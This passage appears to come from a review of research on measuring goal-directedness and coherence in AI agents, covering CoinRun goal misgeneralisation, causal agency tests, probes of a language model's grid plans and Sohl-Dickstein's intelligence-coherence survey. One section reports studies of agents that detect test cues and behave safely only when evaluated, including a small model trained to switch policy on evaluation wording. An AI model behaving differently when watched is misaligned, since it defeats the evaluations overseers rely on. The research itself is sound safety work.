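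The verdict also depends on which devices the observer considers. If they include every possible computer program, some of those programs plan ahead, so describing an agent as a device takes only a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest favouring programs that run quickly. But the agent hypothesis isn't penalised for its planning, so everything might then look like an agent, and they propose compensating for this with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the resulting probability is subjective, and in their subtitle they call this a relative definition of agency.

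### Random rewards and random choices

Another approach avoids searching for the best goal. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how often a policy would turn up if someone drew a reward function at random and followed the best policy for it. They divide this by how often the policy would turn up if someone chose every action at random:

score = P(policy | random rewards) / P(policy | random choices)

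A policy that is the best one for many reward functions scores above 1.

The score can be worked out exactly for a world with two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch. There are four policies, so choosing one at random gives each a probability of 1/4. Each of the four possible moves gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. With a discount factor near 1, a policy's value depends almost entirely on its long-run average reward per step. Staying in A forever earns a per step, staying in B earns b, and going back and forth earns m, the average of the two rewards for switching.

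Always staying is best only if a and b are almost equal, since otherwise an agent in the worse state should move. As the discount factor approaches 1, the probability that a and b are close enough for staying to be best goes to 0.

Always switching is best when m is greater than both a and b. For a given m, this happens with probability m². The average of m² is the variance of m plus the square of its mean, 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24, so the score is 7/24 ÷ 1/4 = 7/6.

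In the remaining 17/24 of cases, the best policy is to settle in the better of the two states. Each state is equally likely to be the better one, so each settling policy has a probability of 17/48 and a score of 17/12.

In larger worlds nobody can count every reward function, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to predict which method produced a given policy. If the classifier gives a probability p that the policy came from random rewards, the score is p / (1 − p). For always switching, a perfect classifier would give p = 7/13, so the score is again 7/6.

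They tried this on 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four actions. The best clue was whether a policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in the same state. Random policies did this more often. Policies optimal for some reward tended to pass through states with more ways out. The chosen clues were not enough to distinguish policies for sparse rewards, where only a few moves earn anything, from policies for rewards spread over every move.

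They also trained versions of the language model Llama 2 on feedback on every word, or on only one or ten random words or word pieces in each text. A classifier could use the versions' internal activity to tell them apart, even on a second set of mathematics problems. This shows that sparse feedback leaves a detectable trace in a model, but the experiment didn't test whether that trace has anything to do with goals.

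### Does always switching serve a goal?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth would reject the score of 7/6 for always switching. In *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), he argues that coherence constrains behaviour only for long-range goals, where the agent cares only about the final outcome. If an agent can also earn something at each step, some set of payoffs will justify anything it does.

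If there are no payoffs along the way, a state is worth only as much as the best state the agent can reach from it next. An agent that switches from A to B when it could have stayed must value being in B at the next step more than being in A. If it would also switch from B to A, it must value A more than B. These can't both be true, so always switching serves no long-range goal, unless the agent is indifferent between the two states. Wentworth rules out this exception by requiring an indifferent agent to choose at random, or by disallowing value functions that score everything equally.

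The table compares the three measures on the four policies. For MEG, each state has a fixed reward, which the agent earns each time a move ends in that state. The agent starts equally often in A and B and makes an even number of moves.

| Policy | Random-reward score | Serves a long-range goal | MEG per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | No | 0 |
| Always switch | 7/6 | No | 0 |
| Settle in A | 17/12 | Yes | 0.69 |
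| Settle in B | 17/12 | Yes | 0.69 |

The measures conflict only on always switching, because they allow different goals. The random rewards can make switching itself a goal, while the other two measures allow only goals about where the agent is. If the random rewards were assigned to states instead of moves, always switching would score 0 and each settling policy would score 2. If MEG's target included the moves, always switching would score 0.69.

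Preferring simple rewards doesn't resolve this either. Suppose only one of the four moves, chosen at random, earns a positive reward. Half the time the rewarded move is a switch, in one direction or the other, and always switching is the best policy, which gives it a score of 2. Each settling policy is best only a quarter of the time and scores 1.

A commuter switches between home and the office every day, but few people would call that aimless. The commuter fails Wentworth's test if the description of each state includes only their location, but can pass if it also includes their bank balance, because a higher balance could then be the long-range goal. A reader of his post raised a related objection, that someone may want to get out of debt eventually and also to act honourably along the way. Acting honourably is a real aim, but it isn't about the final outcome.

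Wentworth's test also has trivial cases. Every policy passes if the agent can never return to an earlier state and can reach each state by only one route. No two of its choices are then between the same states, so they can't contradict each other. A language model writing a text is in this position if each state is the whole text so far, because the only way to reach a given text is to add its words in order.

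Xu and Rivera checked whether their classifiers agreed with Wentworth in a game where a taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. They took policies trained to play the game and changed 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The changed policies should have scored lower, but the classifiers rated them about the same as the originals. The ratings didn't change even when Xu and Rivera swapped north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. They concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring something else, such as how often the taxi stayed in place.

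## Checking whether the inferred goal holds in new situations

If there is cheese behind the first of four doors and a mouse always enters that door, its behaviour fits two goals equally well: getting cheese and entering the first door. More observations of the same kind won't show which goal better predicts what the mouse does, so the observer has to change the situation.

To test whether a mouse enters the first door because it wants the cheese behind it, researchers could move the cheese behind the third door. A mouse that wants cheese should then switch doors, while one that wants to enter the first door, or does so out of habit, should keep using it. Researchers could also leave the cheese where it is, block the first door and open a longer route, which only a mouse that wants the cheese has a reason to take. Or they could change what the mouse's action causes, for example by building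 a passage from the first door to an empty room.

A mouse that carries on as before may not know that anything has changed, so the observer has to let it find out, perhaps by giving it several tries. The mouse must also be able to handle the new situation. If it is too fat for the third door, the observer can't learn what it wants from its failure to go through.

### The agent that ran past the coin

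CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on computer-generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. During training, an agent trying to get the coin would therefore act the same way as one trying to go right.

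The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The reward function didn't cause the problem, since it rewarded only getting the coin. If the agent had died or got stuck, the team would have called it a failure of capability.

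Counting coins would have hidden much of this, because a player running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than interest in coins. A more revealing result was that an agent trained by another method turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

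When Langosco's team placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. So the agents could learn to pursue the coin, but the original levels gave them no reason to prefer it to the right-hand end.

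The agent's behaviour in the test fitted the goal "go right", but it might instead have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues checked this by making the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through every time, which supports "go right". The training method had also produced a critic, a part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would therefore have wrongly predicted what it did when it reached the wall.

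The team found similar results in other games.

| In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| A yellow line to reach | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Reward for opening chests, with two chests per key | Two keys per chest | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

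In the second game, it isn't clear that the agent made a mistake, because its training never showed whether colour or shape mattered. In the third, the agent had needed keys to open chests, and it kept collecting them when it had more than it could use. An observer who saw only the training levels could not have told whether the agent wanted keys or chests.

### A causal test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of experiment to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

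In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The ice is slippery, so it moves the way it intended with a probability of 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it aims left, its chance is 0.30. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice, the cheese or both.

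| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese, aiming right | Chance of cheese, aiming left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The third row is the most informative. The cheese is still usually on the right, but the mouse now usually slides the wrong way, so it should aim left. A mouse that merely heads for the smell of cheese would keep aiming right. The mouse needs repeated trials under each set of conditions so that it has a chance to learn what changed and adapt.

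Two further experiments show what the mouse is adapting for. In the first, the experimenter gives it the same chance of cheese on either square. If it still adjusts its aim to the ice, it wants to be on a particular square. If it stops, the square was only a means of getting cheese. MEG cannot always distinguish these two cases. In the second, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If its choice still follows the cheese, it is reacting to the cheese regardless of what its choice achieves.

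A thermostat fails the test. Suppose it turns on the heater whenever the room is below 20°C, and someone rewires the heater so that it cools. At 18°C the thermostat still turns the heater on, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone.

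They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process would produce a different policy if actions had different effects, but the finished policy is frozen and generally would not adapt. By this standard the finished CoinRun agent is probably not an agent, although it competently ran to the right in levels it had never seen. A language model is harder to classify because it can respond to a change described in its prompt without further training.

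Unlike scores based only on what a system does, the test can distinguish a system that adapts to achieve an outcome from one that produces it by chance. For example, a rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly blocks the water perfectly, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. The test can also reveal an influence that a system's designers overlooked. One proposal for safer recommendation systems was to reward them for clicks predicted by a model of the user, not for real clicks, so that they would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the designers built that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model, and then the recommendations. The system would therefore be adapting to its own influence on people.

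The proof that the method finds the right agents and goals relies on the strong assumptions that every agent makes the best choice under every change and that the experimenter can set up any relationship between the variables. A real mouse that adapts slowly could violate the first assumption. The result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If they leave out the cheese, the method will label the mouse's position as its goal. The method also wrongly identifies a person and a robot assistant that share a goal as a single agent.

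### What past behaviour can rule out

Experimenters can't test every change to an AI's environment in advance. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can predict about the AI's behaviour after an untested change. They start with favourable assumptions: the observer knows the AI's goal, the AI chooses whatever it believes will serve that goal best, and the AI has learned exactly what its actions do in the original environment.

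In one example, an AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to help as many patients as possible. There are five equally common types of patient.

| Patient type | High blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

B helps 60% of patients and A helps 40%, so the AI chooses B. Now suppose all its patients take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high. Types 1 and 4 already had high blood pressure, so their results stay the same. Nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5, who make up 60% of patients, respond when their blood pressure is high. A could therefore help anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and B anywhere from 40% to 100%.

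The AI hasn't seen those cases either, so it has to rely on its own model of the disease. The paper constructs two models that match all the data. In one, B helps 80% of patients on the second drug and A helps 20%. In the other, A helps 80% and B helps 40%. A competent AI could have learned either model, so the observer can't predict which treatment it will choose.

The observer can rule out A only if B is better even in the worst case for B and the best case for A. Let s be the share of the original patients who already had high blood pressure, and let a and b be the shares of those patients that A and B help. If the AI has no other information about a patient, the condition is

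s(b − a) > 1 − s

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. If s is 0.5 or less, the condition fails even when B always works and A never does. If 80% of the original patients had high blood pressure, and B helped 90% of them while A helped 20%, the left side would be 0.56 and the right side 0.2, so the observer could rule out A.

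Seeing the AI in several environments can narrow the possibilities. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any choice. This assumes that the observer knows the goal. If the AI instead pursues a proxy, such as its own idea of recovery, and the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to real recovery, past behaviour again rules nothing out. If the AI counts at least 90% of real recoveries as recoveries, B's advantage by the AI's standard has a lower limit of −0.64, which is looser than the −0.4 limit when the AI's goal is real recovery.

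Past behaviour also reveals little about some of an AI's beliefs. It can never show whether the AI thinks a patient would have done just as well if they had belonged to another social group, which is one definition of fairness. It does limit how much harm the AI can think it causes. Choosing B harms a patient who would have recovered only with A, and since A helps 40% of patients, the AI can't believe that B harms more than 40%.

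All these limits allow for any belief that fits the data, however strange. An observer who knows more about how the AI generalises, or about cause and effect in its environment, can predict more. The limits are a reason to test an AI in conditions close to those in which people will use it, since predictions based on tests in other conditions may have no support.

### Lack of ability and lack of goal

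An agent that does poorly after a change may have stopped behaving coherently, or it may be pursuing a different goal. Langosco's team tried to distinguish these cases using the comparison between agents and devices described earlier. They recorded paths through a small grid and calculated how well each hypothesis predicted them. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
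|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, as in training | 20.8 | 5.7 | Over 99.9% |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 30.0 | 14.1 | Over 99.9% |
| Gets stuck after a change of starting point | 69 | 72 | 7% |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 30.5 | 10.5 | Over 99.9% |

The second and third paths would both score badly on reaching the goal, but only the third looks aimless. The calculation was possible because the grid was small and the team considered only its squares as goals. The team acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

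Everitt and colleagues compare a language model's results with what its skills allow, so that they don't blame it for a lack of skill. In their tower-building task, the blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. A model comparing blocks of 8.0 and 7.6 cm would put them in the wrong order about 36% of the time if it measured each block once, and about 7% of the time if it measured each 16 times. Repeated measurement would therefore help a model whose goal is to build the tallest tower.

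The researchers ran 10,000 simulations to work out how tall a tower each model was skilled enough to build. A program took the real block heights, added the errors the model had made when its only task was measuring, and picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest.

In another task, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal in height as possible. The researchers separately tested how many arrangements a model could think of, how accurately it could work out their heights, and how well it could pick the best one. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers. A random action replaced the model's chosen action one time in five, and a Wikipedia excerpt appeared as a distraction just as often. In a final version, the model had to do all of this and also measure the blocks. Each model did every task and sub-task 30 times with three, four and five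 blocks.

A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks, and it measured something different from overall performance. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. The scores also agreed with the results of a persistence test, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could give up or start again. This consistency suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model, though a general weakness at combining skills could also explain it.

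The team excluded runs in which a model didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. Most of these runs came from smaller models, and excluding them may have hidden some of those models' worst failures. The team also had to exclude reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses, so the results from spring 2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

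### Looking inside the model

In their grid study of February 2026, Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B with evidence from inside the model. They used grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, with varying wall densities. For each combination of size and density, they generated ten random grids and ran the model ten times on each.

The behavioural tests changed one thing at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, did not significantly change the results, as expected if the model was pursuing the goal square and not following a habit such as going right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the team removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. The team guesses that the model had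 learned to associate keys with progress in games. Its attraction to keys was similar to that of the agent that hoarded them, but far weaker.

The team trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each cell of the grid with about 70% accuracy. Its predicted positions for the model and the goal were, on average, less than two steps from the true ones. The team used these predictions to draw the map that the model seemed to represent internally, then worked out the best moves on that map.

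The model chose one of the best moves on the decoded map 82.5% of the time. Its move was right on the decoded map in 57.9% of the cases where it was wrong on the real grid. More than half of the apparent failures could therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the layout rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

However, some of those matches must be luck, because one or two of the four possible moves usually lie on a shortest route, and even an arbitrary move will often suit a mistaken map. The real grid also explained the model's moves better than the decoded map did. On average, 86.9% of moves were the best available on the real grid. The team suggests this is because the probe had to output a single position for the model and a single position for the goal. When they allowed several candidates for each, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real grid did, but more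 candidates also make it easier to match any given move.

A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it. To test whether it does, the team replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the kind of position the probes had read, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the team replaced activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its answer. It is therefore still unclear whether the decoded map guides the model's choices.

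Decoding a map from the model doesn't establish its goal either, because the prompt contained the grid and a model trying to avoid the goal square would also have to represent that square's location. A decoded plan would be better evidence. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the model had reasoned about it and 41.5% of the time before, compared with 25% for guessing. A large probe might compute the route itself, but the largest of the three that the team tried wasn't consistently the best, which is some evidence that the plan was in the model. The plan was either short or hard to decode, though, since the best probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing.

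### Agents that recognise tests

All of these experiments assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined what happens without that assumption, using a simulated grid where an agent has to cross a bridge over lava. In the tests, visible guardrails always lined the bridge. One agent avoided the lava with or without guardrails. Another took the safe path when guardrails were plentiful and a risky shortcut when they weren't.

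| Share of runs that failed | Always careful | Careful near guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| In tests | 0.009% | 0.008% |
| Outside tests, with guardrails half the time | 0.024% | 48.4% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs, and more runs of the same test would not have distinguished the two agents. The paper's theorem generalises this to any two policies that act identically in every situation a test covers: no result of that test can show which one the agent has. This is almost true by definition. The practical concern is that any cue that tends to accompany tests can allow an agent to behave well in them and differently elsewhere. The agent doesn't need to understand that it is being tested, since the second agent did this by reacting only to guardrails.

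The theorem shows that such policies are possible, not that they are common. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and accepts that tests can still find failures and measure a system's reliability under the conditions they cover. But the condition is realistic. In 2026, system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models, describe signs that models notice when someone is evaluating them. A model that notices a test may not behave differently in it, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

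Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to switch between two policies, giving one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced ordinary use. It chose the correct label every time on new questions, but rewording the announcements reduced its accuracy to 15.9%. It then gave the "ordinary use" label only once in 1,440 attempts, and about two thirds of its answers contained neither label. The model had therefore learned to respond to particular wording rather than to the difference between an evaluation and ordinary use. An evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed a problem but would almost never have seen the policy for ordinary use.

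One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. An agent can't behave differently in tests if nothing it observes distinguishes them from ordinary use, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much its behaviour can differ, based on how informative the available cues are. In a simple version, half of all cases are tests, and the best possible guess about whether a case is a test is right 60% of the time. The probability of any action can then differ by at most 20 percentage points between tests and ordinary use. That is still a large difference for an action that needs to happen only once to cause harm.

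The other remedy is to examine the model's internals, which could in principle distinguish two policies that give the same answers in every test. Researchers would need to know which internal features belong to a goal the model pursues everywhere and which belong to behaviour it shows only under certain conditions. Santos-Grueiro describes this as an open problem.

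## Asking experts to rate intelligence and coherence

A researcher can ask people to judge the coherence of things too different to take the same behavioral test, such as a crow, a company and a language model, which can't all be put through the same maze or given the same shopping budgets. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher who later co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected such judgments in 2023 from a small group of scientists he knew. He measured rated coherence, meaning how coherent people judge an entity to be.

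Sohl-Dickstein wanted to test an assumption behind one argument about AI risk, in which a superintelligent AI pursues its goal so relentlessly that even a small mistake in the goal is disastrous. He called this degree of consistency "supercoherence", meaning far more coherent behaviour than any person or institution shows, and doubted that it comes with intelligence. People seem to be the smartest animals, yet they constantly work against their own aims. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they were rarely pursuing some other goal, and small changes in a prompt's wording could alter what they did. His "hot mess theory" was that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

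### How the survey worked

Four people each listed one kind of entity: well-known machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people, or institutions such as companies and governments. The lists had 60 entities in total. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. The person who listed the organisms also ranked intelligence, so 14 people took part. All of them had a PhD or were working towards one, and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

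The intelligence question was "How intelligent is this entity?" Sohl-Dickstein added that he meant capability and "explicitly not" competence, so raters should try to ignore how effectively an entity used its intelligence. The coherence question had three parts:

- how well an observer could explain the entity's behaviour as an attempt to "optimize a single fixed utility function"
- how well its behaviour matched "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals"
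- how far it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"

Raters were to consider how machine learning models behave in use, not during training. The instructions also told them not to overthink the task and warned that many of the choices would be impossible.

Sohl-Dickstein took several precautions against bias. He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis, let other people choose the entities, and shuffled the starting order for each rater. Each rater judged only one of the two attributes, so nobody could make the rankings fit a belief that intelligent things are less coherent. He also promised not to publish the names of the people on the list, so that raters could be frank. The list included some fictional characters, which he had decided before the ranking to analyse separately, but their ranks were too erratic to interpret.

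### What the raters thought

Sohl-Dickstein averaged each entity's ranks and plotted intelligence against coherence, with separate plots for living creatures (including people), organisations and machine learning models. In all three, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. One reader described the relation as strong for creatures and machine learning models and moderate for organisations. Another thought that the people, taken alone, gave the theory little support. The people ranged only from about average intelligence upwards, because the person who listed them had been uncomfortable naming anyone unusually stupid. This narrow range makes a trend harder to see.

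When Sohl-Dickstein plotted all the entities together, rated coherence fell as rated intelligence rose within each category, but the trends didn't line up. At the same rated intelligence, machine learning models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures. He suggested that evolution might explain this, because extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals put it to good use. He also thought the gap might be an artefact of comparing things that people don't know how to compare. Only two of the five intelligence raters put the language model GPT-3 above an oak tree, and at least one put every organisation above every person because organisations are made of people.

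The raters largely agreed about intelligence, even across categories, but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein wrote that the disagreement about coherence should make readers suspicious of what that question measured. He called the survey a pilot that aggregated the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds, and he called its results suggestive. He still concluded that the results were a reason to worry less about a superintelligence relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal.

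### Three questions in one

Sohl-Dickstein phrased the coherence question in three ways because he hoped to make it clearer. But the three versions can have different answers.

| Entity | One fixed goal | Goals that fit together | No self-undermining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A doctor who also raises children and sings in a choir | No | Yes | Yes |
| A candidate who wants only to win, but keeps insulting voters | Yes | Yes | No |

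A rater who focused on the first question would rank the candidate above the doctor, and one who focused on the third would do the opposite.

Strictly speaking, the doctor also passes the first question, because a utility function can give weight to patients, children and singing. Every behaviour fits some utility function, so a literal reading would give all 60 entities the same rating. The raters must have had a narrower kind of goal in mind, which the prompt didn't specify.

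A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought the first two questions make people imagine an agent that wants one specific, well-defined thing. That would explain why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. The survey would then show only that more intelligent agents can pursue more complicated and varied goals, which is unsurprising. The commenter thought the third question was about parts of an agent that push in opposite directions, as when someone repeatedly makes and abandons the same commitment. An agent with very complicated goals could still be rated coherent on that question.

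### Rating what is easy to understand

Raters may also have scored how well they understood an entity. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so because people understand fewer of the things that crows do.

In the invented example below, 90% of each animal's actions serve its goals. A rater counts an action as coherent only if it serves a goal and the rater can see how.

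| Animal, from least to most intelligent | Actions that serve its goals | Share of those the rater understands | Rated coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea anemone | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| Lizard | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Crow | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Chimpanzee | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Rated coherence falls steeply with intelligence, although the animals are equally coherent. It would fall even if the more intelligent animals were more coherent. For example, if 70% of the anemone's actions and 95% of the chimpanzee's served their goals, the anemone would be rated 70% coherent and the chimpanzee 38%.

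Lauro Langosco, whose team trained the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, made a similar objection. He wrote that simple behaviour is easier to describe as maximising something, and that even a ball rolling downhill can be described as minimising its potential energy. Another reader imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The thirsty tree won't pull the lever, but it still seems coherent because a simple description covers nearly everything it does. A tree or a thermostat would probably do badly in the tests described earlier, which change what an agent's actions cause. The raters had no results from such tests and probably pictured each entity in its usual surroundings.

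A simple agent also has fewer ways to seem incoherent. Someone who runs the heating with a window open is working against themselves. A thermostat in the same room wastes as much heat, but we don't blame it, because it can't close windows. More intelligent agents have more options, so their failures look more like disarray than inability. One reader suggested that they also seem erratic because they live in more varied environments. The writer Gwern disputed this, pointing out that ants live in far more places than sloths and that thermostats work everywhere from the deep sea to space probes. He thought their behaviour, rather than their environment, was more varied, and that people behave in complicated ways because it gives them power over their surroundings.

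Psychologists have found other influences on how people judge minds. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving triangles and a disc, and nearly all the viewers described the shapes as characters with aims. In 2007 Carey Morewedge and colleagues found that people attribute more mind to things that move at about human speed. Raters have probably never seen an oak tree make a mistake, because it moves so slowly. Also in 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare pairs of characters, which included a frog, a robot and God. The answers varied along two main dimensions, the capacity to feel and the capacity to plan and act. To rank very different entities in a single order, raters have to combine such impressions, and they may do so differently from one another. None of these studies measured judgments of coherence, so they only suggest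 ways the 2023 ratings could have gone wrong.

### Averages and disagreement

Averaging several raters gives a steadier result than relying on one, but how much steadier depends on how far they agree. If the average correlation between two raters is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. A reliability of 1 means a new panel of the same size would produce the same averages, and 0 means its averages would be unrelated to the original panel's.

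Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation between raters was 0.7 for intelligence and 0.2 for coherence. The reliability would be 3.5/3.8 = 0.92 for the five intelligence raters and 1.2/2.0 = 0.60 for the six coherence raters. With 60 entities, the average coherence rank of a typical entity would have a standard error of about six places, so the order of two entities ten places apart would be quite uncertain. Raising the reliability of the coherence ranks to 0.9 would take 36 raters.

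Random disagreement among the raters can't explain the negative trend, because noise tends to weaken a trend. With reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.60, a true correlation of −0.8 would appear as about −0.8 × √(0.92 × 0.60) = −0.59. Sohl-Dickstein also reported that the standard errors were smaller than the effect. Disagreement alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the survey, as some readers did.

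But disagreement matters more if the raters understood the question differently. Suppose four raters take "coherent" to mean simple, and two take it to mean good at achieving goals. All six rank four entities from 1 to 4, with 4 the most coherent.

| Entity, from least to most intelligent | Rank from each of the four | Rank from each of the two | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.0 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
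| C | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| D | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |

The average coherence rating falls steadily as intelligence rises, but a third of the raters saw exactly the opposite. The average doesn't measure what either group meant by coherence, and a panel with two raters who saw coherence fall and four who saw it rise would have reversed the trend.

Having 60 entities doesn't solve this problem, because only six people interpreted the question. A simple check is to plot each rater's coherence ranks separately against the average intelligence ranks. If each rater's trend were equally likely to rise or fall, all six would fall 1 time in 64, and at least five would fall about 1 time in 9. Sohl-Dickstein published the anonymised data, so anyone can run this check.

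### From a mixed list to future AI

The way people chose the entities could have produced part of the trend. One reader pointed out that the listed organisations were well known, and that both intelligence and coherence help an organisation become well known. Suppose that half of all organisations are intelligent and half are coherent, independently, and that an organisation becomes well known if it is at least one of these. Then every well-known organisation that isn't intelligent is coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones are. Intelligence and coherence are therefore negatively correlated among well-known organisations, although they are unrelated among organisations in general. The lists of well-known people and AI models could have the same problem. The list of organisms is less exposed to it, because organisms such as oak trees aren't well known for their intelligence.

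The machine learning models were also a mixed group, all from early 2023 or before. They included a simple classifier for small pictures, the image models ResNet-18 and CLIP, the Go program AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3. The models differ in purpose as well as capability, since an image classifier has one narrow job while GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives. Gwern doubted that anyone in the survey was qualified to judge what ResNet-18 wants. None of the raters had seen anything like the agents of late 2026, which can sometimes complete research tasks that would take a person most of a working day.

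A trend across different kinds of thing may not hold within one kind. Larger species of mammal generally live longer than smaller ones, for example, but large breeds of dog live shorter lives than small breeds. Likewise, a ranking that runs from a picture classifier to GPT-3 can't show whether a language model becomes less coherent as its developers improve it. Researchers would have to compare successive versions of one kind of system to find that out. *The Hot Mess of AI* did this for error-incoherence and got mixed results.

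Sohl-Dickstein accepted that the trend might end at some level of intelligence. Sufficiently intelligent agents might examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent, and he suggested that people may do something like this when they form organisations with a mission. One reader added that this should be easier for an AI system than for a person, because engineers built it and it is easier to modify than an evolved brain. Sohl-Dickstein proposed watching for intelligence and coherence to start rising together, which he would take as a warning that the more frightening kind of misalignment had become more likely.

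Another reader expected coherence to become useful to an agent only at fairly high intelligence, probably above the average person's. On that view, no ranking of existing animals and machines could settle the matter. The reader disliked holding a belief that no current experiment could test, but still thought it was true.

### Relabelling the ranks

*The Hot Mess of AI* presents the survey alongside its experiments on language models. To make the two comparable, the paper reverses the coherence ranks and calls the result "error-incoherence". But nobody had asked the raters about repeated runs or errors. It's hard to say what the error-incoherence of an oak tree or a parliament would be, since neither has a set of correct answers and nobody can run a parliament repeatedly from the same starting point.

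The two measures can also conflict. A broken model that gives the same absurd reply to every question has an error-incoherence of 0, but a rater might well call it incoherent. The survey therefore doesn't measure the same thing as the experiments.

In Sohl-Dickstein's survey, one group of experts ranked intelligence and another ranked coherence. When Sohl-Dickstein combined the groups' averages, the AI systems ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Using separate groups was one of the survey's strengths, because it kept the raters' theories about how intelligence relates to coherence out of the result. But it also means that no expert judged more intelligent AI systems to be less coherent, although the summary on Anthropic's blog says that experts did.

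In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM called it "unserious" to report the survey as a separate line of evidence. That is harsh, but he is right that the survey adds little to the experiments. It was more useful as a source of the hypothesis they tested.

No one seems to have published a replication with new raters. *The Hot Mess of AI* reuses the original data.

### Messy agents that win

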